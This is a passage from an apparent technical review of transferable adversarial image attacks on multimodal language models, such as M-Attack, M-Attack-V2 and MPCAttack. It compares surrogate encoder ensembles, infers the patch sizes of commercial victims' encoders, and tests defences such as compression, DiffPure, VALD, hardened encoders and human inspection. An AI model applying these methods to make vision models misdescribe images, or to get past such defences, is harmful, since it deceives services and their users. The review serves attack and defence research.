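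Training also matters. In LAION B/16, alterations from the other LAION models score 0.57 and 0.61, while those from OpenAI's models score 0.40 to 0.53. The training method can matter more than patch size. In DINOv2 Base, alterations from the two patch-14 CLIP models score only 0.13 and 0.24, while those from DINOv2 Small score 0.45.

Zhao and colleagues then dropped DINOv2 Large and BLIP-2 for poor transfer, with averages of 0.29 and 0.32 over all other encoders. They did not apply a strict cutoff, since OpenAI's patch-14 CLIP model averaged 0.30, lower than BLIP-2, and is not listed among the exclusions. The matrix has no entry labelled ViT-G/14, the patch-14 encoder in the final ensemble.

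### Pairs and mixtures of four

Next came pairs with the same patch size. The ASR figures, in per cent, are for 100 image pairs:

| Surrogate encoders | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 models, patch 14 | 91 | 5 | 81 |
| Two CLIP models, patch 14 | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| Two CLIP models, patch 16 | 96 | 16 | 91 |
| Two CLIP models, patch 32 | 79 | 70 | 59 |

Zhao and colleagues kept the patch-32 pair, because it was the only one that worked well on Claude, and added two more encoders. They compared six such mixtures:

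| Added to the two patch-32 CLIP models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/16 and LAION B/16 | 99 | 68 | 90 |
| DINOv2 Base and LAION G/14 | 97 | 65 | 93 |
| LAION B/16 and LAION G/14 | 99 | 73 | 93 |
| OpenAI B/16 and DINOv2 Base | 98 | 63 | 96 |
| OpenAI B/16 and DINOv2 Small | 97 | 59 | 90 |
| OpenAI B/16 and LAION G/14 (chosen) | 99 | 67 | 97 |

The choice among the six hardly matters, since most of the gaps are within the margin of error. The final ensemble has an advantage only in the share of GPT-4o descriptions that contain all the keywords, at 40% against 28% for the next best mixture. Zhao and colleagues add that the chosen encoders' attention concentrates on the main object, but they support this only with example maps.

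Comparing the two tables supports the coverage explanation. On each victim, the mixtures do about as well as the best pair. They reach 59 to 73% on Claude 3.7, where the patch-32 pair reached 70%, and 97 to 99% on GPT-4o, where the patch-16 pair reached 96%. The extra encoders added nothing on Claude, but they did little harm even though they made up half of the average. The different objectives therefore seem to fit into one alteration without much conflict. This helps an attacker who does not know the victim's encoder, but it can be explained without a common core of features that transfers everywhere.

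The pairs also suggest that M-Attack-V2's steadier gradients don't make up for the lack of a patch-32 encoder. Without one, M-Attack-V2 reaches at most 16% on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking. The original M-Attack, with one patch-32 encoder among its three, reached 37% on the same model without extended thinking.

### Whether victims share a patch size with their best surrogates

One could infer that Claude's encoder of that period had patches of about 32 pixels, and that those of GPT-4o and Gemini had smaller ones. This assumes both that a surrogate's patch size determines which victims it can fool and that a victim has the same patch size as the surrogates that fool it.

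Removing encoders from M-Attack's ensemble gives only weak evidence for the first claim, because its patch-14 encoder is also the largest and the only one trained on LAION. The encoder pairs in M-Attack-V2 separate these factors better. The patch-16 and patch-32 pairs each appear to consist of one OpenAI model and one LAION model, all of the same "B" size, so training data and model size cannot easily explain the difference in their results. Switching from patch 16 to patch 32 raised the ASR on Claude 3.7 from 16% to 70% and lowered it on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 91% to 59%.

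The DINOv2 pair provides independent support because it differs from the patch-14 CLIP pair in training method, training data and size but has almost the same pattern of results across the three victims. It also shows that a surrogate does not have to come from the CLIP family to fool GPT-4o.

Further evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who ran AttackVLM with each encoder separately on 1,000 pairs, without crops. Li and colleagues found far lower rates for this attack, but the order of the encoders is still informative. The figures are ASR in per cent at a threshold of 0.5:

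| Victim model | OpenAI B/16 | OpenAI B/32 | LAION g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude-3.7 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 5.3 | 39.7 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.4 | 11.3 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.7 | 13.3 | 26.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.3 | 1.7 | 11.6 |

The encoders in the first two columns differ in patch size but have the same size and origin. ViT-B/32 does better on both Claude models, while ViT-B/16 does better on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0. The pattern therefore appears in another group's experiments and does not depend on cropping.

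The three open models allow a test of the second claim, because their encoders are public and all have a patch size of 14. The patch-14 surrogate is the best on all three, as the claim predicts, though it is also the largest surrogate. But on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ViT-B/32 did better than ViT-B/16, although 16 is much closer to 14. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B shows the same order, with 8.7% against 4.9%. A victim on which patch 32 beats patch 16 therefore need not have 32-pixel patches. (Qwen2.5-VL does merge blocks of two by two patches before they reach the language model, which gives units of 28 pixels, so a looser version of the claim might survive.)

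Resizing makes the inference even less certain. Gemma 3 enlarges images to 896 by 896 pixels, so one of its patches covers only 3.5 by 3.5 pixels of a 224-pixel source image. Nobody outside the companies knows how Claude or GPT-4o resized such images. A model with small patches might also respond best to alterations made with ViT-B/32 if an earlier processing step removed fine detail.

M-Attack's cropping could explain why patch sizes 14 and 16 behave similarly. The attack enlarges each crop, so a 14-pixel patch covers 10 to 14 pixels of the original image and a 16-pixel patch covers 11 to 16. These ranges overlap with each other but not with the 23 to 32 pixels that a 32-pixel patch covers.

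The most plausible explanation is that Claude-3.5 and 3.7 responded to coarser patterns than the other victims. It is unclear whether this still holds for Anthropic's newer models. With the same three encoders, M-Attack does far better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on either older model. Repeating the Sonnet 5.5 run without ViT-B/32 would show whether the attack still depends on that encoder, and help test the guess that a change in Claude's own encoder made it more vulnerable.

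### Weighting the encoders

Both M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 average the encoders' losses with equal weights. FOA-Attack favours those whose loss is falling slowly, because equal weights, as Jia and colleagues argue, let an attack concentrate on encoders that are easy to fool. For encoder $i$ at step $k$, with $m$ encoders in total, they compute

$$S_i=\frac{\mathcal L_i^{(k)}}{\mathcal L_i^{(k-1)}},\qquad W_i=m\,\frac{e^{S_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{S_j/T}}.$$

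The ratio $S_i$ is small when the loss has just fallen a lot. The weights add up to $m$, so they vary around 1. The temperature $T$ determines how strongly the weights depend on $S_i$, and Jia and colleagues set it to 1 after trying several values.

At that temperature, the weights barely move. If the loss of one of three encoders falls by 10% in a single step while the other two losses stay the same, that encoder gets a weight of 0.93 and the others get 1.03 each. A 10% fall in one step is very fast, since a loss that declined smoothly from 0.8 to 0.3 over 300 steps would fall by about 0.3% per step. The crop also changes between steps, so the ratio partly reflects which crop the attack drew.

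The ablation is consistent with such a small effect. With equal weights, FOA-Attack's ASR drops from 81% to 79% on GPT-4o and from 16% to 13% on Claude-3.5. These drops amount to two or three images out of 100, which is too small to be evidence of a difference.

Equal loss weights do not give the encoders equal influence. The attack adds their gradients and takes the sign at each pixel, so an encoder with larger gradients determines that sign more often. Scaling the encoders' gradients to the same length before adding them would address this.

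The choice of encoders has a much larger effect than these weights. Removing ViT-B/32 lowered M-Attack's score on Claude-3.5 by 23 points. Choosing encoders also sets weights indirectly, since patch-32 encoders make up a third of the average in M-Attack and half in M-Attack-V2.

### Encoders from outside the CLIP family

MPCAttack combines encoders trained in different ways. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that an alteration computed only on CLIP models overfits to what CLIP training emphasises. They keep M-Attack's three CLIP models and add DINOv2 Base and the image encoder of InternVL3-1B, a small open multimodal model. InternVL3 also generates descriptions of the source and target images, and the attack mixes CLIP's embeddings of these descriptions into CLIP's embeddings of the images.

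The attack scales the CLIP, InternVL3 and DINOv2 features to length 1 and joins them into one long vector per picture. It then pulls the altered image towards the target and away from the clean source. With $s_t$ and $s_s$ as the cosine similarities to the target and the source, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{\omega s_t/\tau}}{e^{s_t/\tau}+e^{s_s/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts and $\omega$ how much the pull towards the target counts. The printed formula divides by $\omega$ instead of multiplying. That must be a slip, because a small $\omega$ would then strengthen the pull. In the paper's supplement, lowering $\omega$ from 2 to 0.5 cut the targeted success rate on InternVL3-8B from 91.3% to 36.9%.

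Li, Xu and colleagues say that joining the features lets the attack balance the kinds of encoder adaptively, whereas earlier attacks optimised each one independently. The formula does not bear this out. When three vectors of length 1 form one long vector, the cosine similarity of two such vectors is simply the average of the three separate cosines:

$$s_t=\tfrac13\big(\cos_{\text{CLIP}}+\cos_{\text{InternVL3}}+\cos_{\text{DINOv2}}\big).$$

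The weight of each kind of encoder therefore stays fixed across steps, much as in plain averaging. The real differences from M-Attack are the push away from the source, the text descriptions, momentum, an uncropped target, and a smaller share for CLIP.

On 1,000 image pairs, Li, Xu and colleagues report these targeted success rates, in per cent:

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude-3.5 | Gemini-2.0 |
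|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 57.6 | 67.6 | 3.5 | 49.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 63.9 | 69.3 | 7.3 | 50.4 |
| MPCAttack | 78.4 | 88.0 | 8.2 | 78.9 |

MPCAttack is far ahead on every victim model except Claude-3.5, where it barely exceeds FOA-Attack. This fits the earlier results, because both new encoders have a patch size of 14.

To find out how much the encoders contribute, the supplement adds them to the older attacks and tests four open victims:

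| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 17.3 | 68.1 | 59.9 | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| M-Attack with added encoders | 24.2 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 33.0 | 51.6 |
| FOA-Attack | 20.0 | 72.3 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| FOA-Attack with added encoders | 32.7 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 42.4 | 58.1 |
| MPCAttack | 32.5 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 58.2 | 63.3 |

The new encoders raise the average by 7.5 points for M-Attack and 9.5 for FOA-Attack. InternVL3-8B belongs to the same family as one of these encoders, which might make it easier to attack, but LLaVA's rates rise by nearly as much. FOA-Attack with the added encoders comes close to MPCAttack on three victims, and most of the remaining gap comes from GLM-4.1V-9B. According to the supplement, the gap is due to joint optimisation, but momentum or the push away from the source could equally explain it.

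Zhao and colleagues ran the reverse test, giving M-Attack-V2 the additional encoders and changing nothing else. The ASR figures for 100 pairs, in per cent, are:

| Attack and surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, four CLIP models | 60 | 61 | 76 | 97 |
| M-Attack-V2, the same four, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 73 | 75 | 83 | 99 |
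| M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack's five encoders | 74 | 62 | 81 | 98 |
| MPCAttack, its own five encoders | 48 | 38 | 49 | 98 |

Adding InternVL3 and DINOv2 to the surrogate ensemble raises the attack success rate by 7 to 14 points on the GPT-6 models. The true gain may be smaller, because M-Attack-V2's rates vary between runs. Measured against its rates in the step-size test, the gain is only 4 points on Astra and 6 on Sol. Keyword scores also rose on all three models, so the two surrogates probably help somewhat.

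It is less clear that the benefit comes from a different kind of training. The larger ensemble has six encoders and the smaller one four, so adding two more CLIP models might also have helped. Replacing a CLIP model with DINOv2 Base in the four-encoder mixtures brought no consistent gain. Testing the smaller ensemble with two additional CLIP encoders on the same GPT-6 models would provide the missing control.

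When both attacks use the same encoders, M-Attack-V2 beats MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models, so a better ensemble can't explain its lead there. Both attacks reach 98% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, so results on that model no longer show which is stronger.

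## Preprocessing, model reasoning and human viewers as checks

Researchers have tested three possible checks on crop-matching attacks. A service could process every image before its model receives it, the model could notice something odd while reasoning, or a person could spot the alteration.

### Compression and purification

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and it might also discard the changes an attack makes to an image. Zhao and colleagues compressed altered images at quality 75, a moderate setting, before sending them to commercial models.

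They also tried DiffPure, a method from 2022 that first adds random noise to drown out the alteration. A diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, then turns the noisy picture back into a clean one. The strength is the number of noise steps. The ASR in per cent was:

| Preprocessing | Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | M-Attack-V2 | 99 | 67 | 97 |
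| JPEG, quality 75 | M-Attack | 91 | 34 | 76 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | M-Attack-V2 | 97 | 68 | 82 |
| DiffPure, strength 25 | M-Attack | 43 | 10 | 32 |
| DiffPure, strength 25 | M-Attack-V2 | 72 | 20 | 56 |
| DiffPure, strength 75 | M-Attack | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| DiffPure, strength 75 | M-Attack-V2 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

JPEG compression made no clear difference to M-Attack-V2's ASR on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but lowered it by 15 points on Gemini 2.5. On GPT-4o, the share of descriptions with all the target's keywords also fell from 40% to 20%, a loss of detail that ASR doesn't measure.

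At strength 75, DiffPure stopped the attacks almost completely. M-Attack-V2 was still one to three points ahead of the older attacks, which is too little to matter.

Zhao and colleagues describe DiffPure at strength 75 as close to regenerating the image. They do not report what strength 25 or 75 does to ordinary pictures. In a common noise schedule with 1,000 steps, 25 steps add noise with a typical size of about 12 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, and 75 steps add about 31. M-Attack-V2's alteration has a typical size of about 11. If DiffPure used that schedule, its noise was about as large as the alteration at strength 25 and nearly three times as large at strength 75.

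Noise of that size leaves large shapes visible but can hide small print, distant faces and fine texture, which the diffusion model then fills in, possibly incorrectly. This would probably do little harm to holiday photographs but serious harm to receipts or medical scans. A fair test would compare the victim model's answers to questions about small details in unaltered pictures before and after purification.

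A defence should stop the victim model from describing the target image and let it describe the source image correctly. The ASR measures only the first, so it can fall even when the model describes the source image wrongly.

### Simple filters and trained cleaners

Jia and colleagues tested six kinds of preprocessing on six commercial models from 2026, with 100 image pairs per model and a success threshold of 0.5. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Total-variation minimisation smooths a picture but keeps strong edges, and bit-depth reduction rounds the colours to fewer levels. ComDefend and DISCO are trained networks that clean pictures. The average ASR in per cent was:

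| Preprocessing | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| Bit-depth reduction to 4 bits | 50.8 | 60.5 | 77.8 |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5 | 56.7 | 73.7 |
| ComDefend | 37.0 | 39.3 | 61.8 |
| Median filter | 34.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | 29.7 | 38.2 | 58.7 |

The median filter, which needs no training, did about as well as the two networks. Reducing the bit depth was less effective. With 4 bits, the remaining colour levels are 17 apart, so an alteration of up to 16 can still move many pixels to the next level.

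IAU-FOA keeps its lead under every defence mainly because it was already ahead without them. Preprocessing lowered its score by 17 points on average, compared with about 20 for MPCAttack and 21 for M-Attack-V2. Its training on different brightness and colour settings may explain the slightly smaller drop. As with DiffPure, the comparison includes no results on clean images, so it can't show which filter offers the best trade-off.

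In the earlier FOA-Attack paper, Jia and colleagues report a far larger contrast under ComDefend. FOA-Attack kept an ASR of 61% on GPT-4o and 55% on GPT-4.1, while M-Attack fell below 10%. I would treat this gap with caution because the two attacks are closely related and, without a defence, were only eight points apart on GPT-4o in the same paper. The difference under ComDefend was more plausible on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where FOA-Attack had an ASR of 25% and M-Attack 13%.

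### Comparing several views of a picture

A mild change to an ordinary image should hardly affect how a model interprets it, but the same change may disrupt an adversarial alteration. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses this difference to detect adversarially altered images and recover their original content.

VALD makes ten copies of each picture by cropping it slightly, masking some pixels, blurring it or compressing it. It then uses the victim model's own encoder to embed the copies and the original, and compares the embeddings. If the average similarity falls below a threshold, the victim describes the original and all ten copies, and a second check compares the descriptions. If they disagree, a separate language model, Gemma-3-27B, writes a new description from the points that most of them share.

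Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD against M-Attack on three small open models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL-4B. Depending on the model, VALD detected 95.5 to 99.7% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of the clean ones. They also measured how closely the final descriptions matched human-written captions of the source images. Unlike the ASR, this shows whether the defence restores the right answer.

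The scores for LLaVA, where 1 means the same meaning, were:

| Images | No defence | Hardened encoder (FARE) | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.722 | 0.672 | 0.723 |
| M-Attack, budget 8 | 0.429 | 0.671 | 0.702 |
| M-Attack, budget 16 | 0.360 | 0.517 | 0.673 |

VALD recovered most of the lost quality, and the score on clean images did not fall even when Kadvil and colleagues applied the full procedure to every image. However, the score is based on comparing general captions, so it probably would not reflect the loss of a phone number or a street sign.

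The defence's main drawback is the time it adds. An image takes 1.8 seconds without a defence, 1.9 if it passes the first check, and 22.9 if it goes through the whole procedure. If 5% of the images are altered, the average is 3.8 seconds, about twice the normal time.

In that mixture, only 57% of the flagged images were altered. If one image in a thousand were altered and the false-alarm rate stayed at 4%, that share would fall to between 2 and 3%, so a service that rejected every flagged image would mostly reject unaltered ones. VALD instead writes a new description, so a false alarm mainly adds delay. The threshold also needs to be adjusted for the kind of image, because the one set on MSCOCO flagged more unaltered images in another collection.

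### What happens when the attacker adapts

In VALD's test of single transformations, the score under M-Attack was 0.359 when all ten copies were crops, practically the same as the 0.360 without a defence. Blur alone reached 0.707, strong JPEG compression 0.701 and pixel masking 0.687.

Cropping would be expected to fail as a defense, because the crops kept 85 to 95% of the picture's width and height, or about 72 to 90% of its area, which is within the range that M-Attack uses. The attack had already selected an alteration that survives such crops, but it had not selected for surviving blur, masking or compression.

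An attacker could also include these changes in the optimisation. Kadvil and colleagues argue that a mixture of transformations is harder to anticipate, but they did not test an attack prepared for the whole mixture. The tests of DiffPure and the six filters also did not include attacks optimised against those defences. These results may therefore overstate how well a defence protects against attackers who know about it. Some protection might remain, because an attack that has to survive more transformations might need a larger or more visible alteration.

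The score under M-Attack rose with stronger JPEG compression, from 0.653 at quality 50 to 0.701 at quality 30. The tests on commercial models used quality 75, which compresses less, so they do not show how well stronger compression would work on those models.

### Hardened encoders

Another defence replaces the encoder with FARE, the hardened CLIP encoder from *Robust CLIP*. Kadvil and colleagues used the version trained on adversarial images with a budget of 4.

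At a budget of 8, LLaVA with FARE described M-Attack's images about as well as clean ones, with scores of 0.671 and 0.672. At a budget of 16, the score on attacked images fell to 0.517, so the protection was only partial. FARE also lowered the score on clean images from 0.722 to 0.672, so a company would have to decide whether protection against rare attacks justifies slightly worse descriptions for everyone.

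This test used M-Attack's ordinary images. A stricter test would add FARE to the surrogate ensemble, as an attacker with access to it could do. The result also comes from a model that normally uses a CLIP encoder, and is little evidence of how much a company would gain by hardening an unknown encoder.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model generates intermediate text before its answer, which might help it notice that an image is strange. Li and colleagues found little sign of this with M-Attack. The attack success rate was 94% on OpenAI's o1. It was 81% on the reasoning version of Gemini-2.0 and 78% on the ordinary version. On Claude-3.7, it was 35% with reasoning and 37% without.

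The paper's tentative explanation is that these models reason only in text and have vision components similar to those of the ordinary versions. If so, more reasoning text would not correct the encoder's errors.

The Claude result fits this explanation best, because reasoning could still change the outcome of an attack that succeeds about a third of the time. But the rates would also stay the same if the reasoning never included a check for manipulation. The test prompt was a request for a description, which is unlikely to lead a model to make that check. Asking the same model whether the picture looks altered would help distinguish the two possibilities.

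Zhao and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 on 100 image pairs. The table shows the ASR and, after the slash, the share of descriptions with at least a quarter of the keywords, both in per cent:

| Attack | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 98 / 89 | 96 / 85 | 93 / 80 |
| FOA-Attack | 94 / 90 | 96 / 90 | 96 / 87 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 100 / 92 | 96 / 90 | 99 / 88 |

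The ASR hardly changed between low and high effort. The keyword scores were three to nine points lower at high effort for all three attacks. This might reflect a small benefit from higher effort, but differences of this size could be chance. The GPT-6 models would be better for this test because attacks on them succeed less often, but Zhao and colleagues ran them only at low effort.

OpenAI's o3 can also inspect parts of a picture while it reasons, so the explanation about text-only reasoning doesn't fully apply to it. M-Attack-V2 still had an ASR of 98% against it. In some examples, o3 mentioned suspicious artefacts, and in one type of response it marked the central area as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but the final description still resembled the target image.

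Zooming in may be a poor check against M-Attack-V2, because it produces an enlarged crop of the altered image and the attack optimises its alteration on enlarged crops. The failure of VALD's crop-only version also suggests this, though a close zoom could show a smaller area than the attack's crops did.

An answer that describes the fruit but adds that the picture looks manipulated can also count as a success in the ASR, since the judge compares the content of the descriptions. The warning could make a large difference to a person reading the answer, but it might make none to a program that uses only the description.

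### What people notice

Zhao and colleagues showed people 50 images in random order, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked them to label each one as altered or clean. They averaged the results over ten groups of viewers but do not say how large the groups were.

| Budget | Altered images spotted | Clean images wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42% | 2% |
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

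Viewers missed more than half of the altered images at both budgets, even though they were looking for alterations. People would probably miss more in everyday use.

The images are still easier to distinguish than the 42% suggests. At a budget of 16, the viewers were very cautious, calling only one clean image in 50 altered. Under the standard model of such judgements, viewers who could see the alteration equally well but had no preference for either answer would label about 80% of the images correctly. At a budget of 8, they would label about two thirds correctly, compared with half by guessing, so the alteration is much harder to see but still detectable.

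A second study compared four attacks at a budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, 32% of M-Attack-V2's and 30% of M-Attack's.

These percentages are only relative. Zhao and colleagues told the participants that half of the images were altered, but all 40 were. Because everyone had to choose exactly 20, the average over the four attacks had to be 50%. M-Attack's 30% means that its images looked less altered than most of the others, not that 70% of them passed as clean.

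People picked SSA-CWA's images much less often than AnyAttack's, even though SSA-CWA changes pixels slightly more on average. The kind of pattern probably matters, not just the size of the alteration, since Li and colleagues describe AnyAttack's alterations as template-like and easy to notice.

M-Attack-V2 also changes pixels more than M-Attack, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that people do not perceive the difference. The study could easily have missed a small difference, because it had ten participants with a spread of eight to ten points between them.
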